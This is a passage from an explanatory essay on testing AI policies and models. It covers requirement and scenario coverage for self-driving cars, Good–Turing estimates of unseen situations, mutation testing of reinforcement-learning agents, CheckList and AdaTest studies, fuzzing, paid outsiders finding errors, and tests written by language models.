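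Full requirement coverage means that each written requirement has at least one test. A school-bus test that ends too early still covers its requirement, even though Waymo's faulty software would have passed the test. Full coverage is also easy to achieve when a team writes the requirements and tests together. Knott and colleagues' Overcooked suite has ten kinds of test for ten desired behaviors, so it covers its whole list by construction.

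Full scenario coverage guarantees one run of every scenario on the list. Functional scenarios are single sentences without numbers, so one cut-in at a comfortable distance is enough to cover "cut-in". Concrete scenarios specify a value for every speed and distance, so a list of them is practically endless.

Situation coverage counts the different circumstances that arise in testing. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) shows that varied circumstances do not always make useful tests. In its simulation, a car drives along a straight, two-lane road 99 meters long, and pedestrians wait on the pavement. Franco-Vivo counted a test as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians who moved at random produced very high situation coverage. But with a single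 pedestrian, only 3.8 percent of 500 tests were interesting, compared with 16.0 percent when the pedestrian had learned by trial and error how to create such situations.

Part of this contrast comes from the setup. Franco-Vivo ended each test as soon as it became interesting, so effective pedestrians had less time to generate further situations. The learned pedestrians also had a smaller advantage in larger groups. With one pedestrian, they produced about four times as many interesting tests as the random ones, but with five they produced less than twice as many (40.2 against 22.8 percent). Still, a pedestrian who wanders about the pavement can cover many positions without ever making the car brake.

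### Covering recorded traffic

If people's lists are unreliable, recorded traffic can be used to check them. De Gelder and colleagues used drone videos of more than 100,000 cars and trucks on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated one and searched its surroundings for ten categories of scenario, such as a cut-in, a braking car ahead or a merge between two vehicles. They found more than 200,000 scenarios.

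One of their measures asks whether the collection contains enough examples of each category under various circumstances. They attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left", and count the scenarios N(L, C) in category C that carry tag L. For a target of *n* examples,

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every tag and category. Suppose the only category is the cut-in, the target is 10, and the collection has 25 cut-ins with a truck and 4 with a vehicle on the left. The coverage is (10 + 4) / (10 × 2 × 1) = 70 percent. The 15 surplus trucks count for nothing, so plentiful data on common events can't make up for a shortage of rare ones.

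With 18 tags and a target of 10, the motorway collection reached 100 percent coverage. With higher targets, coverage eventually fell below 100 percent because some combinations were rare. For example, a surrounding vehicle moved to the right in only 12 of the lane changes with a vehicle behind. All 18 tags describe the vehicles around the car, so the perfect score doesn't measure coverage of snow or roadworks.

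Another measure is the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario, which was about 75 percent. In the remaining moments, there were no other vehicles or none were doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100 percent.

That may be a reasonable fix, since driving with nothing ahead is part of motorway driving. But the same method can make any list look complete. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, the two categories "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would cover every moment while leaving out nearly everything that matters. Software that falsely detects cut-ins will also raise coverage.

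They therefore also count the share of nearby vehicles that have a main role in at least one scenario. For vehicles in the same lane and within 10 meters ahead, the share was 100 percent. It dropped considerably when they included neighboring lanes or the road behind, because few of the ten categories involve vehicles there. The category "no leading vehicle" would not have raised the share, since it involves no other vehicle. A developer who looks only at covered time could miss an entire direction from which hazards might come.

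Mühlenstädt and Bause compare a simulation with real traffic by representing each scene as a graph, in which points are road users and lines are relations between them, such as "follows" or "comes toward". They wrote 18 patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 simulated scenes. Overall, 62 percent of the road users were part of at least one pattern.

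One pattern is a cut-out at an intersection, where the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes whatever is in front of it. It appeared in 8.2 percent of the real scenes and 0.3 percent of the simulated ones, or about six simulated scenes when the real rate would predict 168. A measure based only on whether the pattern occurs would still count it as covered. Simple following was more common in the simulation, at 42.3 percent against 31.8. The simulation also had gaps within the patterns it included. For example, when a car drove behind another with a third alongside, the third car rarely moved at 12 to 15 meters per second, though this is common on real roads.

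### Weighting items by how often they occur

A plain coverage figure treats a daily event and a once-in-a-lifetime event alike. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of the covered items:

weighted coverage = Σ pᵢ over all covered items *i*,

where pᵢ is the share of encounters in use that belong to item *i*. In Schallau and colleagues' list of road layouts and road users, 15 classes account for 85,120 of the 113,767 segments. A suite with one test for each of these would cover about 4 percent of the roughly 365 possible classes but 75 percent of the driving.

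Full weighted coverage would mean that every item the policy encounters has a test. Weighted coverage is the measure closest to an aggregate score, and it shares the weakness that rare items hardly affect it, however dangerous they are. For example, a suite can omit a child running into the road with almost no loss of weighted coverage.

The probabilities usually come from records of past use, which raises a difficulty. A kind of situation that has never appeared in the records has no recorded frequency, but its true probability isn't zero. Alan Turing and I. J. Good met the same problem while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Their solution, now called the Good–Turing estimate, needs only the kinds that have appeared exactly once. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives it as

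share of future encounters of an unseen kind ≈ Φ₁ / n,

where Φ₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of records. If 10,000 records contain 40 kinds of situation that occur once, the estimate is 40/10,000 = 0.4 percent.

This works because any of the 10,000 records could have come last. Forty of them are of a kind that no other record shares, so each of those would have been a kind not seen before if it had come last. The chance that the next record will be of a new kind is therefore about 40 in 10,000.

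The algebra agrees. A kind with probability pᵢ is absent from *n* independent records with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen kinds is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance that a kind appears exactly once is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of the estimate:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for rare kinds, so the estimate is very slightly too high on average.

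If the unseen share is 0.4 percent, a fleet that has 100,000 encounters a day will have about 400 of kinds that aren't in the records. The estimate doesn't show what these kinds are or how dangerous they might be. It also covers only their combined share, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* emphasizes, so the 0.4 percent could be one moderately common kind or hundreds of very rare ones.

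Developers may also want more than one record of each kind of situation before they trust their tests of it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds with fewer than a chosen minimum number of records. Good and Turing's reasoning implies that kinds seen exactly *k* times make up about (k + 1)·Φₖ₊₁/n of future encounters, where Φₖ₊₁ is the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. Suppose 40 kinds occur once, 15 twice and 10 three times in 10,000 records. Then about (40 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 10)/10,000 = 1 percent of future encounters will be of kinds with fewer than three records.

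The estimate requires independent records from the same conditions as later use. A car that drives past a street parade may record ten similar odd encounters in a row. The estimate then comes out too low because none of these encounters counts as a kind seen only once. Records from Phoenix are also a poor guide to driving in San Francisco.

Good–Turing estimates also depend on how the records are divided into kinds. The estimate is 100 percent if every record counts as its own kind because no two are exactly alike, and zero if the only kinds are "motorway" and "other road". The method can therefore reveal that a list is missing items, but only at the chosen level of detail.

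### Damaging the policy on purpose

All of these measures count an item as covered once a test has exercised it, whether or not the test could have noticed a failure. A suite in which every oracle always returned "pass" would have the same coverage as a strict one. Mutation testing checks the oracles too. The tester makes damaged copies of the system, called mutants, and runs the suite on each. If the suite detects the damage, it has "killed" the mutant:

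mutation score = (mutants killed) / (all mutants).

In ordinary software, a mutant might have a plus sign changed to a minus. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) instead adds faults to the training of reinforcement-learning agents. These faults imitate mistakes that programmers really make, and include noise in the reward, a wrong formula for the error that training minimizes, and a missing signal that an episode has ended. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Because training involves chance, the team trained 20 agents with the fault and 20 without it for each combination of task, algorithm and fault.

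It then applied three rules for when a mutant counts as killed. The simplest pairs each damaged agent with a healthy one and requires the damaged agent's average reward to be less than 90 percent of the healthy agent's in at least 80 percent of the pairs. Another compares the two groups' rewards with a statistical test. The third requires damaged agents to differ from healthy ones by more than healthy agents differ from each other. Of the 12 mutants for the pole task and an algorithm called A2C, the first rule counted 7 as killed, the statistical test counted 10 and the third rule counted all 12.

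The mutation score rose from 58 to 100 percent, although the agents and the test environment were the same each time. The ratio of averages missed the subtler faults because luck in training masked them. When the reward was noisy, only a quarter of the pairs showed a clear drop, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Mutation scores can nevertheless separate good suites from bad ones. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) also damaged agents in ways that imitate real faults. Their method could distinguish programs that generate strong test situations from those that generate weak ones, so it can help a developer judge whether a set of situations is adequate.

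A perfect score guarantees only that the suite detects the faults on the list. Mutants so badly damaged that any test will catch them inflate the score. Other agents may learn to behave normally despite the fault. No behavioral test can or should detect these mutants, so the tester has to remove them or accept a maximum score below 100 percent. The score also concerns training faults that show up across a group of agents, so a suite that distinguishes 20 damaged agents from 20 healthy ones may still not reveal whether a particular agent is damaged.

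An easier version for a hand-written suite is to damage the finished policy. A tester could give an Overcooked agent a fixed position for its partner, so that it no longer knows where the other cook is. If its pass rate on the partner tests stays the same, those tests don't measure whether it responds to its partner. Knott and colleagues in effect ran a check like this with a planner that has practically no memory, and it passed 75 percent of the tests meant to require memory. Empty responses, a cruder mutant, also survived, passing 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks.

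### From full coverage to a safe policy

Suppose a developer reports 100 percent coverage and no failures, and concludes that the policy is safe to use. The argument needs five premises:

1. The list includes every kind of situation that the policy will meet in use.
2. The policy has passed a test for every item on the list.
3. Within each item, the policy always behaves as it did in the test.
4. The tests fail all unacceptable behavior.
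5. The policy and its surroundings stay the same after testing.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Coverage measures only whether the tests reach every item. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage because each item without a test is a definite gap that someone can fill, whereas high coverage doesn't show whether the other premises are true.

The list of situations to test is usually the weakest point. For a car, it typically comes from the operational design domain, the conditions the developer designed the car for. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a car has to cope with the conditions it actually meets, and they leave open how to measure the difference between those conditions and the design domain. If 0.4 percent of encounters are of an unlisted kind and the policy fails in half of them, it will fail in one encounter out of 500, even if it never fails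 in a listed situation. Dividing the list into finer categories doesn't add the situations it omits.

Splitting an item such as "cut-in" by speed and distance makes it more reasonable to assume that the policy behaves uniformly within each item. But every split lengthens the list, and a list fine enough to make the assumption safe is too long to test. Developers can instead run several variants of each item, as Knott and colleagues did, and treat the results as a sample. This gives them a failure rate with a margin of error for each item, but no longer a proof that the policy handles the item safely.

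Whether the tests catch all unacceptable behavior depends on the oracles. Mutation testing gives some evidence of whether they do, but only for the kinds of damage the tester has tried.

The last premise fails whenever the policy is updated. The software release that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. It did not change the list of scenarios or the tests, so any scenario coverage Waymo had calculated before the release would have been the same afterwards.

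## Situations that test authors do not think of

A coverage list contains only what somebody thought to put on it. When a policy passes every test and then fails in use, there are three likely reasons. Nobody may have imagined the situation, so there was no test for it and no coverage item to show that a test was missing. Somebody may have imagined it but judged it too rare or too harmless to test. Or the team may have tested it with too little variety. For example, a sentiment classifier could pass negation tests that use "didn't" and later fail on "can't say I".

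Outsiders usually can't tell whether a test was missing or inadequate. Waymo, for example, may have had no test for stopped school buses, or one that ended too early. The team needs to know which, because varying its existing tests won't uncover a situation it never imagined, and brainstorming won't help with one it has already considered and dismissed.

### What a list of capabilities adds

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much people miss when nothing prompts them. They gave 18 people with some training in language software two hours to find faults in the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six got no further help. Another six received short descriptions of the CheckList capabilities, such as negation and the order of events. The last six received the descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests and could look at ordinary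 labelled examples of the task.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the person who found it thought it at least worth investigating and fixing. Someone who had written no tests rated the bugs again and got nearly the same totals.

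The people without help tested typos, vocabulary, synonyms and, occasionally, who did what to whom. None of them tested the order of events, one of this model's worst skills. They obviously knew the difference between "before" and "after" but didn't think to check whether the model could distinguish them.

The list increased the number of tests by about three quarters and the number of serious bugs per test by about 40 percent. Templates seem to have added much less, since the increase from 5.5 to 6.2 bugs is well within the variation among six people. That may be because BERT was so bad at many of these skills. Five examples will almost certainly expose a model that fails 90 percent of the time. If the model fails 10 percent of the time, five examples will miss the fault 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), while 198 independent examples would almost never miss it. However, Ribeiro and colleagues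 report that people without templates often overlooked bugs because they tried too few variations of the right idea.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the list. The same researchers wrote the list and had already found that BERT failed badly on most of its entries, so people who used it were looking where there were bugs to find.

A stricter trial involved the Microsoft team responsible for the company's commercial sentiment classifier. The team already used public benchmarks and had built its own for features such as negation and emojis. In a session of about five hours, Ribeiro and colleagues explained their method but did not share their own tests. The team came up with about 30 tests, built about 20 of them with the researchers' help, and found many previously unknown bugs.

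The benefits the team reported match the three kinds of gap. It said it had tested capabilities it had not considered before, capabilities it had considered but left out of its benchmarks, and capabilities, such as negation, that its benchmarks tested less thoroughly. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the bugs the team would have found by simply spending five hours looking for them.

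The team knew what its customers wrote, so it also thought of tests that the researchers had missed despite spending far longer on the subject. These tests covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou", implied negation as in "I wish it was good", and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as one about a room with no air conditioning.

### Gaps that everyone shares

Neither study can count the bugs that nobody found. There is a standard way to estimate such a number, which biologists use to count fish. If two testers find n₁ and n₂ bugs, with *m* of them in common, the estimated total is

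N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one tester finds 20 bugs and another finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second tester found half of the first tester's bugs, so she presumably found half of all the bugs, which makes 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

This estimate works only if every bug is equally likely to be found and the testers search independently. If there are another 50 bugs in situations that neither tester would think of, the estimate is still 30. People who took the same courses and work from the same list don't search independently, so a large overlap between their findings is weak evidence that few bugs remain. Any remedy for blind spots therefore has to draw on something the testers don't share, such as a program that generates tests, a real accident, an outside tester or random sampling.

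### Programs that search for failures

Fuzzing is an automated search that generates large numbers of test situations, often by altering earlier ones, and it can try combinations that a person would find too odd to write down. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three simulated tasks: a weak car that must rock its way out of a valley, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and a car in city traffic. In random testing, the agents failed in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of situations, respectively.

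Each method ran for 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every run five times. They counted failures, which they call crashes. They also used a program to group the failures by their recorded movements, to estimate how many kinds each method had found. For the robot, one group contained forward falls and another backward falls.

| Method | Robot: crashes | Robot: kinds | City car: crashes | City car: kinds |
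|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three tasks, but its 291 crashes in city traffic were of only two kinds. Random testing found about half as many crashes there and three times as many kinds. A developer who wants to know about unimagined situations should care more about the kinds, because the two-hundredth version of the same collision adds almost nothing. (The city results are rough, since MDPFuzz's crash count varied a great deal from run to run.)

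Random testing did surprisingly well on the simpler tasks, mainly because it is fast. It ran about 445,000 tests on the robot in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400 because it spends most of its time checking whether a test is new.

To exclude impossible situations, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy completed the same task. Like the filter that Betten and colleagues use, this also discards any situation in which both policies fail. The second policy for the city car failed in 2.5 percent of random situations. If the tested agent also failed in all of those, the check would discard about a third of the agent's failures, and these would be the ones that the developers of both policies had overlooked.

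The researchers then trained the robot further on the crashes that each method had found, and ran the fuzzers again. QDFuzz found 42 percent fewer crashes after the robot had trained on the crashes from QDFuzz, but training on those from CureFuzz made the robot crash 48 percent more often under random testing. Only training on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which were few but came from varied terrain, reduced crashes under every method, by 2 to 80 percent.

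Kang and colleagues had also set aside 1,000 random situations. The original robot failed in 16 of them. The robot trained on QDFuzz's crashes failed in 19, including about 15 that the original had handled. The training therefore fixed about a dozen failures and caused slightly more new ones, although it looked like a large improvement by the fuzzer's own count.

Even in an automated search, people decide what the program may vary and what counts as a failure. For the car in the valley, Kang and colleagues varied only the starting position. For the city car, they varied the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, among other things, and a failure meant a collision or a late arrival. This search could never reveal that a car drives past stopped school buses, because someone would first have to think of the problem, add a stopped school bus to the simulation and count driving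 past it as a failure.

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help choose which situations to test. In its example, GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulator in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, picks out quantities such as gravity and the length of the pole, and writes tests that vary them. This could find a quantity that a tester overlooked, but only if the simulator's programmers had included it.

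A person's hunches can also make a search much faster. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a person first states which values should make the task hardest. The program then tests near those values first and spreads the tests as evenly as it can. On the pole task, this method found its first failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing and between 658 and 2,341 for four more elaborate methods. Three of those four look for failures where the reward is low, but every successful run of this task earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show where the agent is close to failing.

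In the valley task, the researchers expected the hardest start to be at the bottom with no speed, but the failures were further up the slope. Their method needed 444 tests to find one, while MDPFuzz needed 96 after 2,000 preparatory runs. Their method still beat random testing, which needed 2,177, because it spread its tests evenly. A hand-written suite based on the same guess, with every test at the bottom of the valley, might have found no failures.

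### Incidents as a source of tests

Test authors don't have to imagine failures that have already happened. Kelly and colleagues began their exam with mistakes people had posted online, and Waymo adds scenarios from its test drives. A test based on an incident describes a situation that can certainly occur, and the people who reported the incident evidently thought it mattered.

There is little evidence on how many blind spots a team removes by adding tests after each bug it finds. Before its CheckList session, Microsoft's sentiment team fixed each bug that it or a customer found and added new examples to its benchmarks. The team still found many new bugs in the session, so adding examples after past bugs had not been enough.

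One reason may be that an incident supplies only one example, so a classifier can pass the new test and still misread similar phrases. A template helps only with variations that someone thinks of. The same situation can also go wrong for a new reason, as when, after the software fix, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus.

Many failures also never become incidents. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) contrasts a bank's fraud detector with software that keeps advertisements off hateful web pages. When the fraud detector misses a fraudulent payment, the customer will eventually complain. When the advertising software misses a hateful page, the company may never learn of it. A test suite built from incidents will therefore cover failures that people complain about better than those that nobody notices.

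### Paying outsiders to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid strangers to find errors that developers had not noticed. They wanted "unknown unknowns", their term for cases where a model is confident and wrong. When a model is wrong but unsure, developers can at least use its low confidence to decide where to look. Developers often overlook a kind of page because it is rare, and a model that has hardly seen such pages can be confidently wrong about them. Real examples included hate speech against dwarves and against data miners.

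The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The pay for these pages rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted reviewers checked the pages.

The rules needed several revisions. In an early version, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hateful, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Attenberg and colleagues then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks. Outsiders, too, search where someone directs them, and here the payments on offer directed the search.

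For comparison, reviewers inspected a sample of pages with equal numbers from each level of the classifier's confidence. In the hate-speech task, they found errors in 9 percent of the sampled pages, compared with 27 percent of the pages that players submitted. In a second task, about adult content, the figures were 16 percent and just over 25 percent.

These percentages overstate the players' success because they leave out the pages that players tried but did not submit. The system showed players the classifier's decision before they submitted a page, so they could drop the pages it got right. The kinds of error are better evidence. A quarter of the errors that players found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with full confidence, whereas sampling mostly found borderline cases. *Beat the Machine* also reports that a classifier trained on the players' errors did badly on the sampled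 ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the two methods find different weaknesses.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that offered rewards for finding photographs that image classifiers got wrong.

The choice of outsiders also matters. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, asked 24 people without technical training to write acceptable political statements that a commercial filter would wrongly flag as toxic. Half were progressives and half conservatives, and each wrote for both sides. Independent raters accepted the examples twice as often when participants wrote for their own side as when they wrote for the other. A development team will probably have the same difficulty imagining what unfamiliar users would write.

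### Tests written by language models

A language model is trained on far more kinds of text than any test author has read, so it might generate situations that people miss. Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest was an early attempt to use language models this way. The tester picks a topic and supplies a few examples. GPT-3, a model from 2020, generates dozens more, and the tool runs them on the policy and shows the tester those that fail or come close to failing. The tester keeps the valid ones, which become the examples for the next round.

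AdaTest leads testers toward failures step by step. In one session, Microsoft's sentiment classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. The probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

They found many of them in topics that had seemed safe. The classifier had failed 4 percent of one CheckList test of plainly positive sentences and none of the sentences in a test of negated positive ones. With AdaTest, the experts discovered that it understood "I really liked this place" but called "I really like this place" neutral. (Microsoft may have changed the product between the two studies.)

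AdaTest mostly helps make the tests more varied. The tester still chooses the topics and has to reject bad suggestions. For example, GPT-3 generated a test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative.

Ribeiro and Lundberg used a tool based on GPT-3 to search for failures in a duplicate-question model on six CheckList topics, and retrained the model until they had trouble finding more. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) then searched the same model with a different tool, also based on GPT-3, and quickly found about five more types of bug in each topic, with many failures of each type. So when a search stops finding failures, there may still be others that a different method would find.

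Current models can write whole test suites on their own. The best evidence on what they leave out comes from tests of ordinary program code, so it applies only indirectly to learned policies. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four recent models had written for complicated Java functions. Where a function could receive a true-or-false value, the tests covered the possible values more than 93 percent of the time. They covered negative numbers in only 24 percent of the relevant cases, and missing values in 35 percent. They also rarely checked what happens after an error.

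Shi and colleagues note that human programmers also tend to test normal inputs and neglect unusual ones. The models may have learned this tendency from the human tests in their training data. Either way, they are least reliable at testing unusual inputs, which is what a team with blind spots would want them to do.

A test suite can also miss a fault because its author and the policy make the same mistake. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and had each model write tests for its own programs. The tests detected 25 percent of the faults when the model wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone, but only 14 percent when it wrote them in the conversation where it had written the program.

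Both sets of tests ran nearly every line of the programs, so the difference did not come from coverage. Tests based only on the description often triggered the faulty behavior less than tests written after seeing the faulty program, yet they detected more faults. This is probably because a model that has seen the faulty program tends to write down the program's wrong output as the expected answer. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't solve the problem.

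Having a different model write the tests may not solve this problem, because different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

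Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A few of the shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so the problem could grow as models improve. At the 60 percent rate, if the test author and the policy are both wrong about such a question, the policy will pass three times out of five.

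Faulty test items can also make a policy look worse than it is. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a model wrote false answers in several languages to test whether another model could judge them. A wrong setting spoiled some of those answers, which made the judge appear biased between languages. The apparent bias persisted in a replication, a large sample and a controlled experiment, and was ruled out only when someone read the generated text.

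As a partial safeguard, that work recommends making each false answer from a correct one by a fixed rule, so that a program can check the change. This is the idea behind metamorphic tests. It avoids relying on a second model's output, but a person has to think of the rule.

### Sampling what nobody chose

A random sample of real use is the only remedy here that includes unanticipated situations in proportion to how often they occur. Random testing in a simulator does not do this, because it draws from a range of situations that somebody defined.

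A sample of 3,000 interactions has a 95 percent chance of including a one-in-1,000 situation, just as 3,000 trials have a 95 percent chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure. A team should be able to read that many in a few weeks and discover a situation that common which its tests had missed. A hand-written list offers no comparable assurance. But the sample has to come from real use, so this method is mostly available after release.

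Rarer situations quickly become unaffordable. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that gets 95 percent of pages right, for hateful and harmless pages alike, when one page in 1,000 is hateful. The chance that a random page is hateful and that the classifier misses it is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one such miss, and along the way they would come across around 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had called hateful. If a new form of hate speech makes up 1 percent of the total, they would need to read 300,000 pages for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single example, whether or not the classifier caught it. A worker who has personally come across this form of abuse could submit an example in minutes.

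Companies usually reduce the work of sampling by reading more of the cases in which the model is unsure. Reviewers then find more errors per page but read fewer of the cases in which the model is confidently wrong, so they lose much of random sampling's protection against blind spots.

Random sampling can turn up situations that a test author didn't imagine, but reviewers still have to recognize which behavior is wrong. A random sample of Waymo's trips might well include a stopped school bus, yet a reviewer who looks only for collisions would mark the trip as a success even if the car failed to stop for the bus.

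Random sampling of real use is the better way to find blind spots that come up often, and the harm that a frequent failure can do easily justifies the effort. A directed search by outsiders or programs is more likely to find rare ones, if someone has pointed it in roughly the right direction. A situation that is both rare and unimagined will probably escape all of these methods until it happens. The Good–Turing estimate can suggest what share of encounters involve unlisted situations, but it doesn't identify those situations, so developers can't use it to write tests for them.
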